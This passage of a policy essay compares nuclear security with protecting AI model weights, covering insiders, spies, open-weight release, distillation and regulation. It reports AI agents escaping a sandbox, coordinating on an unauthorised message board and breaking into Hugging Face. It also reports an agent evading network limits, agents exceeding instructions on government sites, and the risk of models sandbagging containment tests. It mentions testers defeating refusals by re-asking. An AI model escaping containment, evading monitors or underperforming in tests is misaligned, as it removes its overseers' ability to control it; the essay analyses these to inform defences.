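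These figures cover only people who went on to do damage. Far more employees have a dispute at work and do no damage, so a company can't treat everyone with a grievance as a saboteur. Bunn and Sagan recommend cheaper measures, such as an effective complaints process and action against bullying managers.

Pay can also encourage people to break the rules. In 2004 an inspector general found that the contractor guarding the Y-12 uranium site had cheated in mock attacks for years. Its managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. Several participants said guards had also disabled the sensors that recorded hits on them. The contractor had scored "outstanding" and earned $2.2 million in bonuses.

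Some insiders do serious damage without intending it. John Deutch, a director of the CIA, handled highly sensitive secrets on an insecure computer connected to the internet. Screening for loyalty would not have prevented this.

### Whether more guards help

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that adding guards can backfire. Engineers often add a backup part to make a machine more reliable, but this works only if a faulty part can't damage the others.

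Any new guard might be working for terrorists. If one guard in a thousand is disloyal, a force of 5 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including a traitor, and a force of 20 has about a 2 per cent chance. Guards may also become less careful if they expect a colleague to check the alarm, a problem known as social shirking. Managers who feel safer with more guards may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

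Ghaffarzadegan simulated these effects in *How a System Backfires*. Adding guards reduced security when some were disloyal, and shirking made the decline worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the site more exposed to traitors. The simulation used Sagan's assumptions, so it shows that his argument is coherent but not how often this happens at real sites.

Bunn (2004) points out in his reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, that nobody has published data on how strong these effects are. Sagan's example of shirking starts with one guard who is 75 per cent effective and takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness for each additional guard. Bunn also starts at 75 per cent but multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards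 succeed or fail independently.

| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each time | Bunn: times 0.85 | Bunn: times 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the gentler versions more plausible, since many sites have large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think the guards are useless. Bunn also argues that a traitor does less damage in a larger force. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers would be a disaster, but one among 20 would make little difference.

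Bunn's argument is strong for a gunfight, where the loyal guards can outnumber the traitor, but weaker for a theft that one person can carry out unnoticed. If an AI company hires ten more administrators with access to its model weights, ten more people could copy them, and the loyal ones give no protection unless they see what the others are doing.

### Vetting, pairs and divided duties

The US armed forces use a Personnel Reliability Program to decide who may work with nuclear weapons. It is meant to catch drug and alcohol abuse and other troubling behaviour. The Air Force permanently removes anyone who deals in drugs. It can reinstate people with lesser problems if they complete rehabilitation, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*. This leniency makes people more likely to admit a problem, because doing so won't necessarily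 end their career.

Sagan credits such programmes with keeping the number of serious insider cases in the American nuclear industry small. But in CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security* he calls them "not perfect" and warns that success can make an organisation complacent.

In January 2014 the Air Force said that 92 of the nearly 200 officers who operated nuclear missiles at Malmstrom, a base in Montana, were believed to have cheated on monthly tests or tolerated cheating. Officers had shared answers by phone, Time's *High Plains Grifters* reports. The Air Force found the cheating during a drug investigation involving three launch officers, according to Fox News' *Key findings in AP nuclear missile corps probe*. A programme that relies on colleagues to report unusual behaviour will struggle to detect misconduct that nearly half of them commit or tolerate.

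Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with nuclear material or carry out a critical task alone. Armed forces routinely follow the rule when handling nuclear weapons, and the Russian units that guard warheads require three people. Camp thinks the rule would probably have helped to detect or prevent Smirnov's thefts, because he could handle uranium alone and nobody questioned it.

If one person in a thousand were a thief and managers paired people at random, both members of a pair would be thieves about once in a million pairs, but thieves choose their accomplices. About a tenth of the insider crimes in one database were conspiracies, and a rule that stopped every lone insider would still have let those through. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons sites tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Yet when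 Bunn surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

The two-person rule also needs care when AI does the checking. If a company has one copy of a model approve what another copy does, that is more like one person signing twice than two people each signing, because whatever misleads or corrupts the first copy may do the same to the second.

Separating duties means that the person who handles the material doesn't also keep its records. Smirnov did both. With a strict, separate accountant, he would have had to fool or recruit a colleague. But his thefts fell within the 3 per cent loss that the plant accepted, so an honest accountant applying that allowance would have missed them. The equivalent in an AI company is to stop engineers from approving their own programs that read the weights, or from editing the logs that record who used the weights.

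Each of these measures takes staff time, which is hardest on small teams. A company with one engineer on the night shift can't apply a two-person rule without hiring another.

### What Soviet spies took

Unlike Smirnov, who had to carry uranium out of a building, the spies who did the most damage to the Manhattan Project took information, so nothing went missing.

The Manhattan Project had isolated sites, censored mail and its own counter-intelligence agents. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to relax this at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because scientists there solved problems faster when they could discuss them. At least four people at Los Alamos passed information to the Soviet Union.

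The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. In June 1945, weeks before the first atomic test, he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who had joined the laboratory at 18, separately described the same method of detonating it, which let Soviet scientists check one account against the other. David Greenglass, an American machinist, supplied sketches of parts.

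The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American design. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that spying had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. On that estimate, spying shortened the American monopoly from six or seven years to four.

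Spies gave the Soviet Union a bomb design but no plutonium. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build a reactor and run a separation plant, and a shortage of uranium held them back for years. In 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which suggests that they could have built a bomb without the stolen design.

Based on this history, Toby Ord expects AI companies' key ideas to leak. That is plausible, though the Manhattan Project is a single case and its secrecy did not fail completely. Germany and Japan, the enemies the project feared most, learned very little about the bomb. Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, which was an ally at the time and had sympathizers inside the laboratory, several of whom volunteered as spies.

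Stolen AI research ideas are similar to the bomb design information Fuchs handed over, because a rival still needs many chips and a training run to use them. Stolen weights are more like stolen plutonium, because the training is already done.

### Secrecy and cooperation

The wartime secrecy also made it harder to agree on controls afterwards. Niels Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was used, hoping to avoid an arms race. In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea and agreed that Bohr should be watched. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945 Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin's spies had already told him about it, so the secrecy hid little from him and gave him another reason for distrust.

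Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the failed attempts at international control, found that secrecy could both help and undermine them. It gave the Americans something to offer in a bargain, but it also kept most officials and scientists out of the early discussions and made the US government reluctant to share technical information that other governments needed to judge its proposals.

AI companies and governments face a similar conflict, because inspectors checking an AI agreement would need to see some of what spies are after. A company could publish the methods that make its models safer or easier to inspect, and keep secret the ones that make them more capable. This works only when the company can tell the two kinds of method apart. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes the model both safer and more useful to a thief.

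### Protecting research ideas

In AI, a good idea can be worth as much as a large number of chips, because better methods keep reducing the compute required for training.

RAND published a separate scale for protecting ideas, with five insight security levels that match its five classes of attacker. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its ideas, such as SL4 for the weights and the second level for the ideas. The experts RAND consulted thought that attacks through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Staff give away a lot in casual conversation and at conferences, and technical controls can't prevent that.

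RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, the approach Groves preferred, in which fewer people know each secret. Suppose each employee who knows an idea has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in any year. If 1,000 people know it, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will leak it that year. If 50 people know it, the chance is about 5 per cent. But those 50 can no longer get help with it from the other 950, and Oppenheimer objected to compartmentalisation for this reason.

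The first two levels mostly require ordinary good practice, and the third adds a formal programme against insiders. The top two would change how a company works by requiring shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. RAND thinks companies may need the government's help to reach these levels.

Models have already leaked through people with legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to come from the French company Mistral. Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an old model. A company that shares its weights with customers therefore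 also faces an insider risk from their staff.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he spent about a year from May 2022 uploading more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Meanwhile, he negotiated with one Chinese technology company and founded another. Prosecutors said that while he was in China, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

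Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that the defence in the former Google engineer's trial argued that a large number of employees and contractors could see many of the documents. The jury rejected this argument, but if true, it is a serious criticism of Google's security. A log of who has opened a file is of little use in finding a thief if thousands of people are allowed to read it.

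In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Justice Department had presented the verdict as the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

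On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, although the standard range was zero to six months. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes Chhabria calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

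A sentence of under a year is unlikely to deter an engineer who expects to make millions from stolen technology. The case also shows the limits of vetting people when they are hired. Prosecutors said Ding began stealing three years after he joined Google, when a Chinese company was trying to recruit him.

### Vetting in a worldwide field

Ding is a Chinese national, but the Manhattan Project's experience suggests that nationality is a poor guide to whom AI companies should trust with sensitive work. In 1940 US Army intelligence advised against employing Enrico Fermi or Leo Szilard on secret work, although both had left Europe to escape fascism. Fermi went on to build the first nuclear reactor with Szilard's help. Among the project's spies, Hall and Greenglass were born in the United States, and British officials had cleared Fuchs.

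Strict vetting would also turn away many honest people. Suppose one applicant in a thousand would steal, and a check catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the others. Among 10,000 applicants, it would stop eight of the ten thieves and reject about 500 honest researchers, some of whom would go to work for competitors abroad. That may be acceptable for the few dozen people who can copy the weights, but applying the check to a whole research department could reduce a company's lead more than the thefts would.

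Nuclear plants can more easily accept losing people to strict vetting, because they need competent operators and can train them, while AI companies compete for a small number of exceptional researchers from around the world. The sensible compromise is to vet people according to the systems they can access, which requires a company to separate its systems first.

### AI and nuclear know-how

Secrecy protects both nuclear sites and AI companies, and AI may weaken that protection by piecing together scattered information. Much of what an attacker might want to know about a nuclear site is already public, in licence applications, environmental studies and court records. According to Lackner and Kara, AI models could also help an attacker write convincing messages to trick or recruit staff, which would make the insider problem worse.

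Secrecy about bomb design has been a weaker barrier than people often suppose. In the 1960s Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Within three years they had a design that experts thought would work. Lackner and Kara also accept that a terrorist group might be able to build a crude device from public information if it had the nuclear material.

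American law is unusually strict about nuclear knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" covers information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. This information is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if no official has classified it and that person has never seen a classified file. Lawyers call it "born secret".

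The doctrine has had one major test in court. In 1979 the government got a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The author had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so the courts never settled whether the doctrine is constitutional.

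A language model could do what that author did, but much faster and for anyone who asks. The law was written for people, and it is unclear how it would apply to a model that works out restricted information by itself. Secrecy also makes models harder to test, because a company can't check whether an answer gives away a weapons secret unless its testers know the secret. Lackner and Kara suggest this is one reason AI developers have paid less attention to nuclear weapons than to biological ones.

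Anthropic addressed the problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after US warheads. The agency's specialists tested Claude, and the two organisations developed a filter meant to distinguish dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. The filter, like the model's trained refusals, does not help once someone steals the weights.

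## After a loss: recovery, open release and models that escape

Thieves who steal plutonium still have to hide it, move it and build a bomb with it, and the police can catch them at any of those stages. A company that loses its model weights has much less chance to prevent harm afterwards.

### Getting stolen material back

In the 1970s the US government set up a team of scientists to hunt for stolen or home-made nuclear devices, after an extortion threat against Boston that turned out to be a hoax. The team, now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, searches with radiation detectors on foot, in vans and from aircraft. Radiation spreads out as it travels, so a detector ten times as far from the source picks up at most a hundredth as much, and lead can block most of that. Searchers therefore need a tip-off first. Most of the radioactive items stolen in transit have never turned up.

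Searchers usually have some time to recover nuclear material stolen by a small group. The IAEA's estimate of seven to ten days for making the bomb parts assumes a skilled team with everything else ready. A group that still had to find a metallurgist after the theft would need far longer. A state with its own weapons programme could make the parts in seven to ten days, but it has little reason to steal the material.

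Governments have recalled nuclear material that they gave away. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied highly enriched uranium to research reactors around the world. It later saw this as a risk and spent decades persuading the owners to switch to less enriched fuel and send the old fuel back. More than 30 countries have given up all their highly enriched uranium. Each shipment reduced the amount left abroad, and inspectors could check this by counting.

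Nobody can recover a stolen AI model the way they might recover stolen nuclear material. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Over a 10-gigabit connection, a thief could copy a file of that size to another country in about 21 minutes, then send it on to ten more. Even if police arrested the thief and seized every computer in the building, they would not know whether another copy existed. Klyman and Piliero point out that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are much easier to notice when they cross a border.

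### Locks on bombs and on models

A stolen nuclear weapon may also be locked with a permissive action link, a device that keeps the warhead from arming until somebody enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe, where allied troops might have been able to use one without permission. Later versions shut down after a few wrong codes. If the lock allows ten attempts at a six-digit code, a thief who guesses has one chance in 100,000.

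The lock protects the weapon but not the metal inside it. A state with weapons experts could take a stolen warhead apart, study the design and reuse the plutonium. A terrorist group would find that much harder, so the lock is most useful against small groups.

Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, has called for a "permissive action link for AI" that countries would want their rivals to use too. Model weights have nothing like it today. A model's trained refusals can't serve as a lock, because a thief can cheaply train them away. Customers can do the same if a company lets them adapt its models. Gomes notes that researchers weakened the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that way. A company can close a customer's account, but it can't cut off a thief who has the weights.

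A closer counterpart would be weights that only approved chips could decrypt, with the company holding the key. Gomes wants chips to have built-in checks that could limit or record unapproved work, whatever model they ran. A thief could avoid these checks by using older chips, and companies have already sold millions of those.

### What a thief can do with the weights

Stolen weights do nothing until someone runs them, and running a large model takes a lot of memory. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips for running Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, say the model needs at least eight Nvidia GB300s. Most people who have the weights therefore can't run them.

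A state could easily get eight chips and would care more about how many copies it could run at once. A small group could rent them. If a cloud company charged $5 an hour for each chip, eight would cost about $29,000 a month, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. The gang would still have to pass the company's checks and could be cut off later. A smaller model would need fewer chips but be much weaker. In Mozilla's figures, the best open model that runs on a single chip scores 23 points below the top.

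Stolen models also go out of date. Since February 2024 the lead on Epoch AI's index of model ability has changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This limits what a state gains from a single theft, but by less than the seven-week figure suggests, because the second-best model is still very useful and the state could continue training the stolen weights. For a group that wants to attack a hospital, a stolen model stays useful until the hospital has fixed the flaws the model can find.

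### Models that anyone may download

Most people who hold the weights of a capable model got them legitimately, because developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download, run and modify. By 2025, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing these models, hosted more than two million of them. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Open models are not far behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported that Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in November 2024. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average for the year so far at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a closed model first matched the scores of today's best open ones. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best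 American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison leaves out models that companies have not released, so the true gap is probably longer.

Open models are further behind at hacking, according to tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and others. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that two Chinese open models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that one of the two, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the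 successor to GLM-5.2. Barry used different tests from AISI, so we can't tell from the two results whether the gap has changed since July.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when organisations with access to the best closed models can find and repair their weaknesses before attackers get equally good models with no working safeguards. That time may be short. Less than five months after the US government imposed an export control on Anthropic's Fable 5, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on the index Raschka used. But that index measures general ability, and open models were probably still catching up on the hacking skills that had alarmed officials.

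### The argument over openness

Open models are useful in ways that closed ones can't match. AISI points out that a hospital or a ministry can run one on its own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Safety researchers can study its insides. Openness matters most to countries that can't train their own models. Gomes cites a study that found large cloud companies offering AI chips in only 30 countries, and argues that if those countries lose access to open models they will depend on a few foreign companies. People may also turn to unsupervised, unofficial suppliers. Washington has strengthened this argument. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that unpredictable US decisions about who may use the best American models have pushed customers towards Chinese ones.

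The argument against open release is that it can't be undone. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI warns that the developer of an open model permanently loses all these options on the day of release. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

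Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) worries more about the spread of open-weight models than about China's own use of AI. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a podcast interview from June 2026, he argued that during the Cold War mutual deterrence dealt with the danger of superpower war, while inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with the danger from everyone else. He said the US government concentrates on staying ahead of China in AI and gives almost no thought to the second danger. He expected a Chinese company to release a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos within eight to fifteen months, after which every criminal organisation would have it.

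Defenders of openness reply that victims of an attack would have the open model too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked closed models for help with its defence, but they refused because of their safeguards. It used the open model GLM instead, according to @IT's Japanese article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Clem Delangue, who runs the company, says that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast.

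Papadatos has the stronger argument. The incident is a good reason to give defenders closed models that don't refuse their requests, which could be done without giving attackers the same models. Gomes's warning about driving people to unsupervised suppliers is persuasive for translation, coding or teaching, but weak for the few abilities that could cause a disaster, because an open release makes unsupervised use certain.

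Nuclear policy offers little guidance on open release because it has nothing comparable. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of how it had made the bomb, but readers still had no plutonium. The Atoms for Peace program did distribute nuclear material, but to named recipients who accepted conditions, and much of it was returned. A developer that releases open weights gives a finished product to people it can't identify and can never take it back. This doesn't settle whether open release is wrong, because millions of people benefit from free models, whereas ordinary people have no use for plutonium.

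### Learning from another model's answers

Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect its abilities, because a rival can still distil those abilities from its answers. A nuclear power station's customers can't get plutonium from the electricity they buy, but an AI company's customers can use the answers they buy to help build a competing model.

Distillation can be cheap. At $25 per million tokens, 10,000 transcripts of 25,000 tokens each would cost a rival $6,250. The rival would still need a decent model to start from and the chips to train it.

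Less than a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies had improperly distilled American models. It also hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of that week, according to @IT. Lawyers disagree on whether copyright covers model weights, so developers complain that distillers have broken their terms of service, but this gives them a claim only against people who agreed to those terms.

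Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. A closed model that refuses to write attacks gives a distiller few examples to learn from.

Overtaking a model through distillation is also harder than catching up with it. Mozilla estimated in September that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, but that the length of task they could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But developers who depend on distillation would then have no better model to learn from.

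### Surety

Gibbons argues in War on the Rocks that AI's biggest gap is what the Pentagon calls surety. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* defines this as keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", which means preventing accidental detonation, theft and unauthorised use. AI companies make money by spreading their models quickly and widely. Gibbons considers their precautions modest, such as first giving Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations that could repair their software. Gibbons argues that if the models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they need the same surety as warheads, and doubts that companies could provide it.

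Control also depends on who may order a launch or a release. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons thinks the head of an AI company who decides to release a dangerous model has a similar kind of power. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach a president, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while the head of an AI company answers mainly to investors.

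Gibbons's description fits open-weight models better than closed ones. A customer of a closed model is in some ways like a NATO air force that trains to drop American bombs. The customer can use the model, but the company keeps it and can cut off access, much as the bombs stay locked until the president releases them. But a president would unlock a bomb once, in a war, while an AI company has to judge an enormous number of requests every day and leaves nearly all of them to automatic filters.

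### The Hugging Face incident

Surety also assumes that the danger comes from accidents or people. Plutonium can leak, as it did at Thorp, but it can't look for another way out after someone seals the leak.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. War on the Rocks reports that tens of thousands of AI agents were working on a task that the test's designers thought impossible. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided into teams. They found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get information that would help with the task.

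Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July. It said none of its own customers' data was affected.

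Sceptics can fairly reply that OpenAI probably made the break-in much more likely by telling the models to hack, loosening their safeguards and giving them a task with no obvious honest solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as part of the explanation. But developers will go on testing models on hard tasks, and a model with no wish for freedom may still break out if its goal is easier to reach from outside.

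### The September pause

Two months after OpenAI tightened its controls, an agent got past them. On 20 September, during a training exercise that was supposed to involve only offline searches, it got round the network restrictions, reached an outside chatbot and asked it for help 18 times. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company admitting that its safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. An automatic switch failed to stop the run, and staff stopped it by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

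The harm was slight, but the delay matters because a model could have sent out a one-terabyte copy of its own weights in that time over a 1-gigabit connection. As far as outsiders know, the models in both incidents stayed on OpenAI's computers, and the company could end the activity by switching them off. If a model copied itself to computers elsewhere, the company would be in the same position as after a theft, except that there would be no thief to arrest.

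OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This was its second halt in three months, according to Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, they had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

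### Keeping a model in

Some defences against thieves, such as a cap on outgoing data, also help to contain a model, but others, such as background checks, do not. Containment is difficult mainly because a model in training needs a web browser and programming tools to learn from, and it can use the same tools to try to escape.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the measures the company has adopted since July. Models in training browse stored copies of web pages and may contact only approved agents. Monitoring systems check a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, since a model that writes down a plan to cheat is easier to catch. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, a 1-gigabit connection could carry less than half a per cent of a one-terabyte file. A model must pass one safety review before staff may use it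 and another before customers may.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of isolated machines, much as the NRC sends mock attackers against a nuclear plant. The models found ways to escape and to communicate secretly, and OpenAI fixed these weaknesses. But a model that held back during such a test would make the containment look better than it was, just as the Y-12 guards made their site's security look better when they knew the plan of attack in advance. Each new model may also find routes that the last one missed, so a passed test is little evidence that the containment will hold the next model.

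OpenAI also has to end containment if it wants to sell its models. Plutonium can stay behind a fence for its whole useful life, but customers want AI agents that can browse the web and use their email. After release, OpenAI depends more on limits built into each product and on alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend without being forced to. The company says it can't yet fully rely on alignment.

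OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that developers should have to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier training run of the kind that went wrong. The company wants these arguments to be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, but admits that this is difficult because models behave unexpectedly at each new level of ability. For now, OpenAI's own staff and a committee of its foundation's board judge whether its arguments are good enough, whereas the owner of a reactor has to convince a government regulator.

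## Regulators and treaties that make protection happen

An American reactor can't legally run without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so its owner has to satisfy the commission. Without that requirement, few owners would choose to pay for enough security, because guards and mock attacks earn them nothing and most of the harm from a theft or a meltdown would fall on other people. No federal law requires an AI developer to hold a licence before it trains or releases a model.

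### Licences, inspections and fines

The NRC approves each site's security plan and then checks whether the owner follows it. Its staff carried out 162 security inspections in 2025, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The inspections covered staff vetting, alarms, training, material accounting and computer security, and included mock attacks. At power stations, inspectors rate most faults on a colour scale from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red. If a fault is green, the owner only has to correct it. Worse faults bring extra inspections and, at the extreme, an order to shut the plant down.

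Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found 64 faults in 2025, 48 per cent fewer than the year before. None was rated worse than green, the lowest level, although two rule violations that the NRC grades on a separate scale were serious enough for stronger enforcement. The fall is weak evidence that sites became more secure, because a government shutdown stopped routine inspections for six weeks, and since June 2025 inspectors have usually checked only the minimum number of items. Outsiders can't investigate further because the NRC withholds the details to keep them from possible attackers.

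The NRC can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine, or change, suspend or revoke a licence. The maximum fine is $372,240 per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation, according to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

The power to stop a business deters neglect more than the power to fine it. Suppose a reactor's owner saves $3 million a year by neglecting a line of sensors. Inspectors have a one in ten chance of finding out, and the NRC would then impose the maximum fine for 30 days, about $11 million. The expected fine is only $1.1 million, so neglect pays. But a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $45 per megawatt-hour earns about $1.1 million a day. If the NRC also closed the plant for those 30 days, the expected loss would rise to $4.4 million, more than the owner saved.

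### The 2026 cutbacks

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to inspect less. They left mock attacks to the owners after 2028, and told staff to check material accounting at power stations "as-needed" instead of every three years and computer security every three years instead of every two (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The change to computer security inspections is hard to reconcile with the NRC's own results. In 2025, inspectors found 41 faults in 26 computer security inspections at power stations, and 20 in 259 checks of everything else. The NRC expects the number of faults to fall as owners gain experience.

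In June the commission also proposed looser rules. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would reduce random drug testing for most employees, end yearly reports on staff fatigue and replace many detailed requirements with general goals. The NRC estimates the changes would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all of it for the industry. That is about half a million dollars a year for each American reactor.

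Lyman objects that the proposal also redefines sabotage so that the NRC would not count an attack causing a meltdown as severe as Three Mile Island's in 1979, because the radiation reaching the public would stay within limits it considers acceptable. The NRC (2026) defends its new inspection programme by saying that plants must still be able to stop a realistic attacking force and can now use their resources more effectively. The commissioners also told staff to step in promptly if security clearly gets worse, but with fewer inspections a decline will be harder to notice.

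### What makes security rules work

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines how the United States gets private organisations to follow security rules in nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, defence contracting, cloud computing, health care and card payments. It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI companies at the time. Little is public about how secure organisations in these industries are, so the study is better evidence about what makes them comply than about what prevents theft.

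The researchers concluded that a working system needs four things: a body with the authority, staff and expertise to run it; clear requirements; checks on whether companies meet them; and consequences if they don't. Their cases show what happens when one of the four is weak.

- **Authority:** An industry group used to run voluntary standards for the electricity grid, and some utilities did not fully follow them. After the blackout of 2003, Congress made such standards compulsory.
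- **Staff:** The office that enforces privacy rules for health records had 30 per cent fewer investigators in 2023 than in 2010. At one point it had 60, for more than a million organisations.
- **Requirements:** The government had not updated its computer security guidance for chemical plants in over a decade, and some plants found it irrelevant.
- **Checks:** The Pentagon let contractors certify their own computer security. Auditors who looked at a sample in 2019 found that some had not even set up multi-step logins.

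Rules can specify a measure, such as a fence, or a result, such as keeping intruders away from dangerous chemicals. Fences are easy to check, but they make little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus. Rules about results suit varied or fast-changing workplaces, but the regulator has to judge whether each company's plan is good enough. An AI regulator would struggle to hire the people best able to judge, because they can earn far more at the companies they would be judging.

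### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to apply this to AI developers. The ratings in the table are theirs.

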